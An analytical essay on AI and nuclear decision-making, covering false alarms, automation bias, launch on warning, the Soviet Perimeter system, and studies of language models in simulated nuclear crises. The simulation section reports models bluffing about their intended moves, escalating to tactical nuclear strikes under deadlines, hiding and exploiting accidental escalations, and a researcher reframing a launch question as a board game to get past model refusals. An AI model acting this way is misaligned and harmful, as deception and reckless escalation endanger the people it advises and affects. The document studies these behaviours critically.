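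An enemy could also cause errors on purpose by spoofing, which means feeding false signals to a sensor or its software to imitate an attack or hide one. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for Congress, warns that a third party might hack the American warning system and insert a false attack. If the United States then fired at Russia, this would be a catalytic war, one that a third party provokes between two others. The third party could wait for a crisis, when leaders would be more likely to believe the alarm.

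### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A person who checks the alarm can catch these errors, as Petrov did, but people often check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but not perfect automated aid did worse than those who did it without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its mistaken advice when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

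Those participants were not warning officers, and training may reduce the problem. Like Petrov, though, they had correct evidence available, but they still followed the machine. Shanahan expects automation bias to be worse in a crisis, when officials are short of time and under extreme stress. Soldiers have made this mistake in war. Horowitz notes that in 2003, misplaced confidence in the American Patriot air-defence system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly attacks on friendly aircraft.

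AI may also make an alarm harder to check. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) observes that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be sure they are correct. Chambers and colleagues attribute the 1980 American false alarm to a faulty computer chip. Engineers can find and replace a chip, but they may not be able to find the cause of a neural network's mistake, let alone in four minutes.

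Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to go through three stages. People first trust it more than it deserves, which encourages automation bias. After accidents and disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves. Horowitz calls this the trust gap, and gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. With experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance.

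Officers in a warning centre may accept a false alarm if they trust the software too much, or ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false if they trust it too little. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous, particularly if a government is enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that is still unreliable. He adds that a little distrust of a good system could be a useful safeguard.

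The model is only a rough guide, as Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies never go through a period of hype. It may also be too optimistic about early warning, because officers get very little of the experience that the last stage requires. They can learn over many years how well a system rejects false alarms, but they cannot learn how well it recognises a nuclear attack until one happens. If developers replace the system with a new version, some of that experience no longer applies.

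Education may help sooner. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI tended to be overconfident in it and more prone to automation bias, and that greater knowledge and experience reduced the problem.

### Fear of losing too quickly

AI could also reduce the time for a nuclear decision without being part of the warning system. Horowitz writes that a government might fear that an enemy using AI could win a conventional war, or kill the country's leaders, before those leaders had time to consider using nuclear weapons. The government could respond by preparing to launch on warning or by giving its commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons.

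Faster weapons have created this kind of pressure before. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, excerpted by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that launching on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles that could hit American missile sites. Under presidents Carter and Reagan, launch-on-warning options became part of the US nuclear war plan.

Launch on warning leaves the decision with the leader, who must make it on evidence from the first few minutes. Pre-delegation lets commanders fire without reaching the leader, so more people can make a fatal mistake. If ten commanders each had an independent 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one doing so would be almost 10 per cent. The Soviet Union combined pre-delegation with automation in a system called Perimeter, though accounts of how it worked differ.

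The roundtable's *Introduction* retells the scholar Scott Sagan's story of a bear that tried to enter a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, during the Cuban missile crisis. The intruder alert spread to other bases, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin it set off the wrong alarm, the one announcing that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed fighters took off.

Horowitz gives good reasons to doubt that fast conventional warfare would push governments this far. Countries already include conventional defeat in their nuclear plans, and losing quickly would not by itself prevent nuclear retaliation. The risk is greater if conventional attacks also damage nuclear command links.

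Chambers and colleagues say that the United States has kept the option to launch on warning, but that its long-standing policy is not to rely on it. They think an American president would feel strong pressure to use it only during a massive attack on the country's nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, and they consider that scenario extremely unlikely. American submarines at sea could retaliate even after such an attack.

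### When faster detection helps

Faster software could instead give leaders more time. Suppose AI let American officers brief the president at minute 6 instead of minute 10. If the deadline for a decision stayed at minute 17, the president would have 11 minutes to decide instead of 7. Horowitz thinks extra time could make a hasty response to a false warning less likely. Chambers and colleagues say that identifying a threat earlier leaves more time to consult advisers and compare options. Two more minutes would matter a great deal to Russian leaders with only seven or eight minutes of radar warning.

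But software cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. In Blair's timeline, radar confirmation would still arrive between minutes 10 and 15, so the four extra minutes would all come before it. The president would have more time to think about the satellite warning, but might give an order before anyone knew whether radar had detected the missiles. The president would lose this extra time if the armed forces moved the deadline earlier, or if the enemy deployed missiles that arrived four minutes sooner.

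Earlier warning also helped to create launch on warning. According to the National Security Archive, the first American missile-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. The scientist Jerome Wiesner saw that sensors able to detect missiles at launch could provide enough time for American missiles to be "fired before they are destroyed". Satellites made launch on warning more practical in the early 1970s. Extra minutes of warning can therefore let a president wait for better evidence or let the armed forces launch.

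The record of false alarms is somewhat reassuring. Chambers and colleagues report that American officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before the president had to make a decision about nuclear weapons. Officials also consider whether an attack makes sense in the political situation. That helps when tensions are low, but in a war it could make a false alarm more convincing. Chambers and colleagues think a misjudgement during a conflict is a greater risk than a launch without a preceding crisis.

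Zatsepina argues that AI would stabilise nuclear relations only under conditions that states rarely meet, including transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. Those conditions matter if one government has to rely on another's systems, but less if a government wants to reject more of its own false alarms, which it can do without its rival's help.

The effect of faster detection therefore depends largely on what a country would lose by waiting. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea could use the extra minutes to compare satellite and radar evidence. If it was still unsure, it could wait to see whether any missiles landed and retaliate later. A country whose whole nuclear force was in a few known places would lose that force if it waited for proof and the attack was real. It would have more reason to use the same software to launch sooner, which would leave it less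 chance of discovering a false alarm in time.

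## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise reports and recommend how a leader should respond to a warning. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that developers are already building tools based on these models to help senior officials plan for crises and compare courses of action. Researchers have been testing the models in war games to find out what advice those officials might get.

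In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models control eight countries in a simulation covering 14 days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and neither study set rival models against each other in a nuclear crisis.

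### A tournament between three models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. On each turn, a model:

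1. assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement;
2. predicted the opponent's next action;
3. announced what it intended to do, and chose what it would actually do.

A model could bluff by announcing one action and taking another. Both sides acted simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice.

The models chose from 30 actions, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. They read a description of each action but did not see the number that Payne had given it, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was bigger. A large enough lead won the game.

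Payne also programmed accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an action numbered 125 (announcing that the government is considering nuclear weapons) or higher, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was an accident.

This table shows the percentage of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each of four levels of escalation. A game a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

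| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat to attack cities (850 or more) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14 per cent in the last column is misleading because it comes from two games in which the accident rule started the full nuclear war. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950), one step below full nuclear war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes (725), which it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed territory, and the program moved it up three steps. Only Gemini ever chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of one game. Claude never did, but it was also lucky, because it often threatened to attack cities and an accident could have turned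 any of those threats into an attack.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The models sometimes became less violent, but none made a concession in any game. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or on about 7 per cent of their moves.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Payne's appendix lists 28 moves with a value of 450 or more that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after only four of them (14 per cent). The main text gives the figure as 18 per cent, with no explanation for the difference.

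The models also handled accidents badly. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider telling the other side, but no model ever sent a message saying that an action had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that this could help it keep its gains. The models on the receiving end treated accidents as evidence of the opponent's character. They had no way to tell what had happened, but a human officer in the same position might have asked whether it was a mistake, as Petrov did.

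### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In those, GPT-5.2 mostly said it would act with restraint and then did so. Its opponents came to exploit this, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In the 12 games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of the eight it played.

The model won these games by escalating. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900 with one, a level between threatening the enemy's cities and issuing a final warning. It reached 450 or more in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

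In one of these games, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to attack Claude's cities and won outright.

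Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that testers should vary the time pressure. That seems right, but his games do not prove that the deadlines caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. According to one briefing, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and success required "decisive nuclear action". According to another, a government facing destruction had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories, though he thinks GPT-5.2 behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines caused the change.

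The mineral scenario is the best evidence for his view, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in it even though the briefing did not mention them. But GPT-5.2 played the scenario only twice.

The deadlines in Payne's games also differed from those in a real crisis, because the loser could not retaliate after the last turn. A real government's enemy would still have nuclear weapons after an ultimatum expired. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent desperation may therefore be a correct reading of the rules.

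### Three versions of 95 per cent

The best-known figure from this study, 95 per cent, appears in Payne's paper for two different results. In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, and in 95 per cent, at least one side reached 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Each figure corresponds to 20 of the 21 games.

Attacks on cities happened in three games, or 14 per cent, and a model chose the attack in only one of them. Press reports gave the impression that AI had launched nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of war games, which suggests far more attacks on cities than there were. Specialists have also mixed up the numbers. At least one side signalled in every game, but *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), a careful critique by two war-game researchers, gives the figure as 95 per cent.

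The figure of "tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games" may overstate actual use, because according to Payne's appendix it covers every action numbered 450 or more, including two threats (850 and 950) in which nothing explodes. The appendix also describes three occasions when a side made one of these threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in those games, the number of games with actual nuclear use falls to 17, or 81 per cent. Some of the strikes may also have been accidents, because a single step up was enough to turn a nuclear threat (350) into a tactical strike (450).

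Nuclear use was also much rarer per move than per game. The models made about 650 moves in total. The appendix contains 28 moves of 450 or more, and the final turns could add at most 42, two for each game, so such moves were no more than about 11 per cent of the total. The per-game figure is still the better guide to danger, since one strike in a real crisis could be enough to start a nuclear war.

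### A game that rewards escalation

Payne's scoring gave the models good reasons to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, so a model had to escalate further than its opponent to win. A one-sided nuclear attack on cities could count as a victory. The rules reduced both sides' forces after nuclear combat but did not penalize killing civilians. Accidents always made an action more extreme.

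One rule directly rewarded tactical nuclear use. Until someone had used a nuclear weapon, the program scored a threat to destroy the enemy's cities as a much milder threat (350). A side that wanted its biggest threats to have their full effect therefore needed someone to use a nuclear weapon first. Payne included the rule to reflect the idea that threats are more credible from a state that has shown it will act, but the rule also makes the high rate of tactical use less surprising.

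The scoring may also explain why no model made concessions. Suppose the opponent launches a full-scale conventional assault (80). If a model responds by returning its forces to their starting positions (0), the gap is 80, but if it pulls back from its forward outposts (−38), the gap is 118 and it loses more territory. A concession could help only if it persuaded the opponent to do less on later turns, and the rules didn't reward the opponent for that. Payne finds the models' refusal to concede "somewhat alarming" and suggests that their training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender. That is possible, but a sensible player who understood the rules might also have avoided concessions.

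Payne replies to a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models to act like Cold War leaders. He says that a familiar setting lets the models use what they know, that each model played both countries, and that models with identical briefings behaved very differently. GPT-5.2's play supports his reply, because the model kept holding back through a long losing streak even though the game penalized it for doing so.

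This reply is a good defence of the differences between models. It defends the overall rates less well, because a rule can raise every model's score and leave the differences in place. It also doesn't fully rule out an effect from the briefings. The profile for the leader of the larger army called him unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and several of Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool come from games in which it played that leader.

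Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding. He also expected newer models, which would perhaps behave differently, to replace the three he tested soon.

### Asking the same question five times

A simpler way to test a model is to describe a crisis, offer it a few options and ask which it would recommend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way, without giving them an opponent to beat or a score to earn. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other countries from building them. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered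 every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Picking at random would have given 40 per cent. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended nuclear force in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

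This result is very different from Payne's, although both studies tested GPT-5.2. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game but only one when answering a question. Still, the difference fits the criticism that Payne's scoring encouraged nuclear use.

More worryingly, the models often answered the same prompt inconsistently. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The figure was 25 per cent for DeepSeek and 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers, although only the order of the options and the randomness in the model's output changed.

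An official who asks a model a question only once cannot see how its answers vary between runs. If the model recommends a nuclear threat on one run in five, asking once has an 80 per cent chance of missing that tendency. Asking five times would still miss it 33 per cent of the time, and asking ten times would miss it 11 per cent of the time. An official who happens to get the one nuclear answer in five may also mistake it for the model's usual answer.

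Consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other (1.9 per cent), although it also recommended no escalation most often (58 per cent).

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged over all eight models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some countries do plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, with different questions, in which models were most aggressive when advising the United States or the United Kingdom. So the effect of the country seems to depend on what the researchers ask.

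Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models.

A model's behavior in one area was a weak predictor of its behavior in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The multiple-choice format may explain some of this. When the team let the models reject all the options on a sample of questions, the models did so in more than half of their arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions instead.

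### The effect of a language or an instruction

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models become more cautious in Japanese. Nine models each advised a country, Alpha, on the last round of a board game. Alpha was the only side with nuclear weapons and had already armed them. A launch would destroy its rival and win the game at once, without any possible retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality, and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win.

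When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Language made little difference when Alpha was losing badly, with launches in 97 per cent of English runs and 90 per cent of Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less in Japanese when it was already winning. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

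Touchent then separated the language of the instructions from the language of the reasoning. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs if the instructions were in English and told it to reason in English. The rate fell to 37 per cent when the English instructions told it to reason in Japanese, and to 7 per cent when both were in Japanese. In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral consequences or the millions of lives at stake, though the instructions mentioned neither.

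A Claude model translated the instructions, so subtle differences in wording may have contributed to the main result. Those differences cannot explain the drop from 93 to 37 per cent, because the instructions in that test stayed in English. But each figure comes from only 30 runs, and a government would be unwise to rely on Japanese as a safety measure when it made no difference for most of the models.

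The difference between the two English results is perhaps more important. Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was not told to reason at length, and in 93 per cent when it was told to think and write out its analysis in English. More thinking can evidently make a model more aggressive if it is thinking about how to win.

Elbaum and Panter found that asking a language model to think about de-escalation can make it escalate less. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' war game with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they asked it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before each move, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. The score fell by 28 per cent when they asked it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions, and by only 8 per cent when they gave it a 50-word summary of research on escalation.

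Elbaum and Panter also lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Lowering it almost to zero cut the escalation score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since anyone can make these changes at no cost.

That conclusion rests on limited evidence from one small model. At the normal setting, the model took only about six nuclear actions in ten simulations, so the drop to zero after the de-escalation prompt involves very few events. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved anything else, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well. Payne's models escalated even though they had to reflect at length before every move, which suggests that an instruction to reflect helps only if it directs the model towards restraint.

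GPT-5.2 shows how much the set-up matters. The figures below count different things, so they are only a rough comparison.

| Test | What nuclear use could gain | How often GPT-5.2 went that far |
|---|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Territory | 17% of appearances |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Territory, or a win at the last moment | 100% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues' questions | Nothing | Under 2% of answers |
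| Touchent's board game in English | Certain victory without retaliation | 100% of answers |

### Whether the models learned it from strategists

Panda and Reddie think nobody should be surprised that language models escalate. The models learn from published writing, and published writing on nuclear strategy is largely about threats, commitment and resolve. Schelling and Kahn are among its standard authors. Much less has been written about how to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, how to stop a nuclear war after a few strikes, or how to live with a defeat.

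Governments add to the imbalance by exaggerating in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing the threat. Officials are more likely to express doubts in private, and those doubts never become training data. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models can be trained on it.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Payne's models produced text about credibility and windows of opportunity that resembles the textbooks. The Japanese result also fits because, as Touchent points out, Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses far more on the victims. But Touchent found the Japanese name of Hiroshima only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning, so any influence from that writing is indirect.

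Other evidence fits Panda and Reddie's account less well, and they call it plausible rather than proven. The big AI companies probably train their models on many of the same strategic texts, yet Claude and GPT-5.2 played very differently. Every model that Jensen and colleagues tested rarely recommended nuclear use, so the texts don't make it inevitable. None of these studies tested the account directly. That would mean training two copies of one model, adding a large amount of writing on de-escalation to the training data of one, and putting both through the same crises.

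Later training may matter as much as the texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. Payne suspects that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could only partly overcome its reluctance, which would explain why the model always stopped short of full nuclear war. Panda and Reddie mistakenly report this hypothesis as a claim that RLHF makes models escalate. Rivera and colleagues' results favour Payne's hypothesis, because the model that escalated most in their games was the only one without RLHF. Payne cannot confirm his hypothesis because he has no access to the details of OpenAI's training.

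He also considers two explanations unrelated to training methods. The models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or the human taboo against nuclear weapons may seem stronger than it is because no crisis since 1945 has put enough pressure on it.

That last possibility is hard to examine with these games. Panda and Reddie mainly object that games between language models provide evidence about language models, whereas war games are meant to study how people make decisions. Payne hopes that such games could eventually help researchers explore human crises too, provided they first establish where the models reason like people. He ran no games with human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

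### Advising a leader

A language model's advice can change for reasons that have little to do with the crisis, which is the most useful finding for a government that wants a model to advise its leaders. The wording, the language, the deadline and chance all affected what some models recommended. A leader would normally see only one answer and might not know that others were possible. Staff could reduce this problem by asking the same question many times, in several forms, and showing the leader how much the answers varied. This takes minutes, so it is feasible in a crisis that lasts for days but perhaps not after a missile warning.

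An AI adviser that has behaved well for years may also be least reliable in a crisis. Its users would mostly see it answer routine questions with no deadline, the conditions in which GPT-5.2 was most restrained. Testing it only on such questions would give a government false confidence, and automation bias could then make officials slow to notice a change in its behavior.

The models also made forecasting errors. Claude, the best forecaster in Payne's tournament, underestimated its opponent by 200 points or more in 6 per cent of its predictions, and GPT-5.2 did so in 11 per cent. Gemini tended to overestimate its opponents' aggression. An adviser that underestimates an opponent could leave a country unprepared, while one that overestimates an opponent could push a leader's estimate of the chance of attack over the B/A threshold.

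An adviser can also influence a decision without recommending war. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make them seem normal. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers in their results, depending on the model. Even a leader who would never fire first might accept a suggestion to issue a threat, and the other side would then have to judge whether it was serious.

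These studies provide much less evidence about how an AI with the authority to launch would behave. Payne writes that nobody proposes giving nuclear decisions to language models, and most nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control of them. In the experiments, the models picked options from a list, and their choices had no effect outside the game. Touchent had to present the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A military launch system would have its own training, instructions, data and safeguards, and it might not be a language model. Neither the 95 per cent in Payne's games nor the 2 per cent in the benchmark is an estimate of how often such a system would fire.

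The reassuring results do not carry over to real crises either. Claude never started a full nuclear war in 14 appearances, but even with a 19 per cent chance of starting one each time, it would avoid doing so in all 14 about one time in 20. A government would need a far lower rate before it trusted any system with a launch order, and it could not establish that rate through games whose rules and stakes differ from those of a real crisis.

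## Threats backed by automatic nuclear launch

A government might let a machine launch nuclear weapons even if it doubted the machine's judgement, because enemies may find a threat easier to believe when no leader has to carry it out. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, and two American strategists want the United States to build one of its own.

### Making a suicidal threat believable

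A leader who makes a nuclear threat against a country with a second-strike capability is threatening to start a war that would destroy both sides. The threatened country can see that the leader would probably back down, so it may ignore the threat. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change. The two countries fought instead, and sceptics of nuclear threats cite the case as failed nuclear blackmail.

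Schelling's solution was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader takes steps that make war more likely without having to choose it. The standard comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve. Governments can do something similar by putting missiles on high alert or by giving commanders authority in advance to launch them, but a person still has to decide to fire. A computer that launches automatically removes that decision, unless it is programmed to weigh the consequences.

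Suppose that a threatened country would lose C by backing down and D in a nuclear attack, and that q is the chance that defiance would bring the attack. The country will back down if q is greater than C/D. With C = 10 and D = 100, the threshold is 10 per cent. The country will defy the threat if it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a human leader would carry it out, and back down if it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a machine would. It will also back down if it thinks there is only a 6 per cent chance that the machine is switched on, with the human leader deciding if it is off, because q is then just over 10 per cent.

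This works only under certain conditions:

- The enemy must know about the device before it acts, and think that it may be switched on. The Soviet doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter because nobody has announced it.
- The enemy must doubt that the owner would switch the device off at the last moment.
- The enemy must still be able to comply. It has to know what would set the device off, and the device has to recognise that it has complied.
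- The enemy must not have already made a similar commitment of its own.

A government could try to make the enemy aware of an automatic launch device by testing it in public, announcing it, or telling the enemy privately. Convincing the enemy that the government can't stop the launch is harder, because no test can prove that there is no hidden off switch. This requirement also conflicts with safety, since an override that could stop a mistaken launch would give the enemy a reason to defy the threat.

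### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed its system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to make sure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. This was the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles, making and communicating the decision. According to most accounts, Perimeter worked like this:

1. A senior official switched it on during a crisis.
2. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
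3. If it detected one, it checked whether its communication links to the leadership still worked. If they did, and no more signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down.
4. If the links were dead, it gave the authority to launch to officers in a deep bunker. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, says that there were three of them.
5. The officers were then to launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

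People therefore made one decision at the beginning and another near the end, although it is disputed whether the second was left to them. Blair, the former missile officer, once described a system in which the sensors would activate the rockets automatically. The Independent reported that he had interviewed Russian scientists who developed it, and that American officials had corroborated key details. American intelligence had also observed a test on 13 November 1984, in which a communications rocket and an SS-18 missile, fired by remote control, took off 40 minutes apart. The test is good evidence that the rockets could transmit a launch order, but not that a machine could give one.

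*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), prepared for the Pentagon, includes interviews in which former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether Moscow had an automatic launch system. General Varfolomey Korobushin said that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a weapons designer, said that Soviet leaders had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about whether Perimeter was ever fully deployed.

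The United States had similar command rockets, but The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that a person had to decide to use them. Perimeter was different because its sensors could start the launch process.

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, may have made a hasty launch less likely. One of its developers argued that a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he would have had more reason to launch on warning. But RAND lists a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. Conventional strikes that cut the links to Moscow would have met one of the system's two conditions, leaving only the sensors and the officers as safeguards. Automation bias could have made the officers a weak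 safeguard. In a study that Field describes, pilots in simulations trusted an automated engine-fire warning and later reported supporting evidence that had not existed.

Perimeter met the first condition for a threat poorly because the public learned about it only in the 1990s. A secret device cannot frighten an enemy, although it can reassure its owner. Lowther and McGiffin (*America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, 2019) say, however, that American officials found out about it and signalled that they would not target Soviet leaders directly. They also cite a retired Russian general who says that the system still works and has improved. In 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded vaguely to Perimeter in an online dispute with President Trump, who did not back down and replied that he had ordered two submarines to new positions.

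### Retaliation and invasion

The Soviet Perimeter system was defensive, because enemies could avoid setting it off by not attacking with nuclear weapons. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry more about a state that invades a neighbour and uses the threat of automatic launch to keep other countries from helping the neighbour. The table compares Perimeter with the American system that Lowther and McGiffin propose and with a hypothetical Russian threat from Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment.

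| System | What sets it off | Who decides after it is on | What the other side must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, on most accounts | A nuclear explosion and the loss of contact with leaders | Officers in a bunker | Not attack with nuclear weapons |
| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | Detection of an incoming attack | Nobody, but the president has chosen the response in advance | Not attack |
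| The Russian threat in the experiment | Detection of a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft | Nobody | Stop defending an ally with missiles and aircraft |

The demands in the first two rows are easy to meet because the enemy only has to keep doing what it already does. The third would require NATO to break a promise, which makes C much larger. Its trigger is also less reliable. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but NATO aircraft fly near Russia in peacetime, so software could misread a patrol as an attack and trigger a nuclear strike even though NATO had complied.

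### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he keeps the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second, the AI system is on.

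| Sample | Perceived chance of a nuclear attack if NATO acts | Willingness to back down | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both) | About 9 points higher | No significant difference |

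*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a preprint of the study, reports about 400 people in each group of the first sample. Automation raised the share who strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported using them, depending on the version. The second study dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on willingness to back down was then too small to distinguish from chance, so some of the original effect may have come from that blunt wording.

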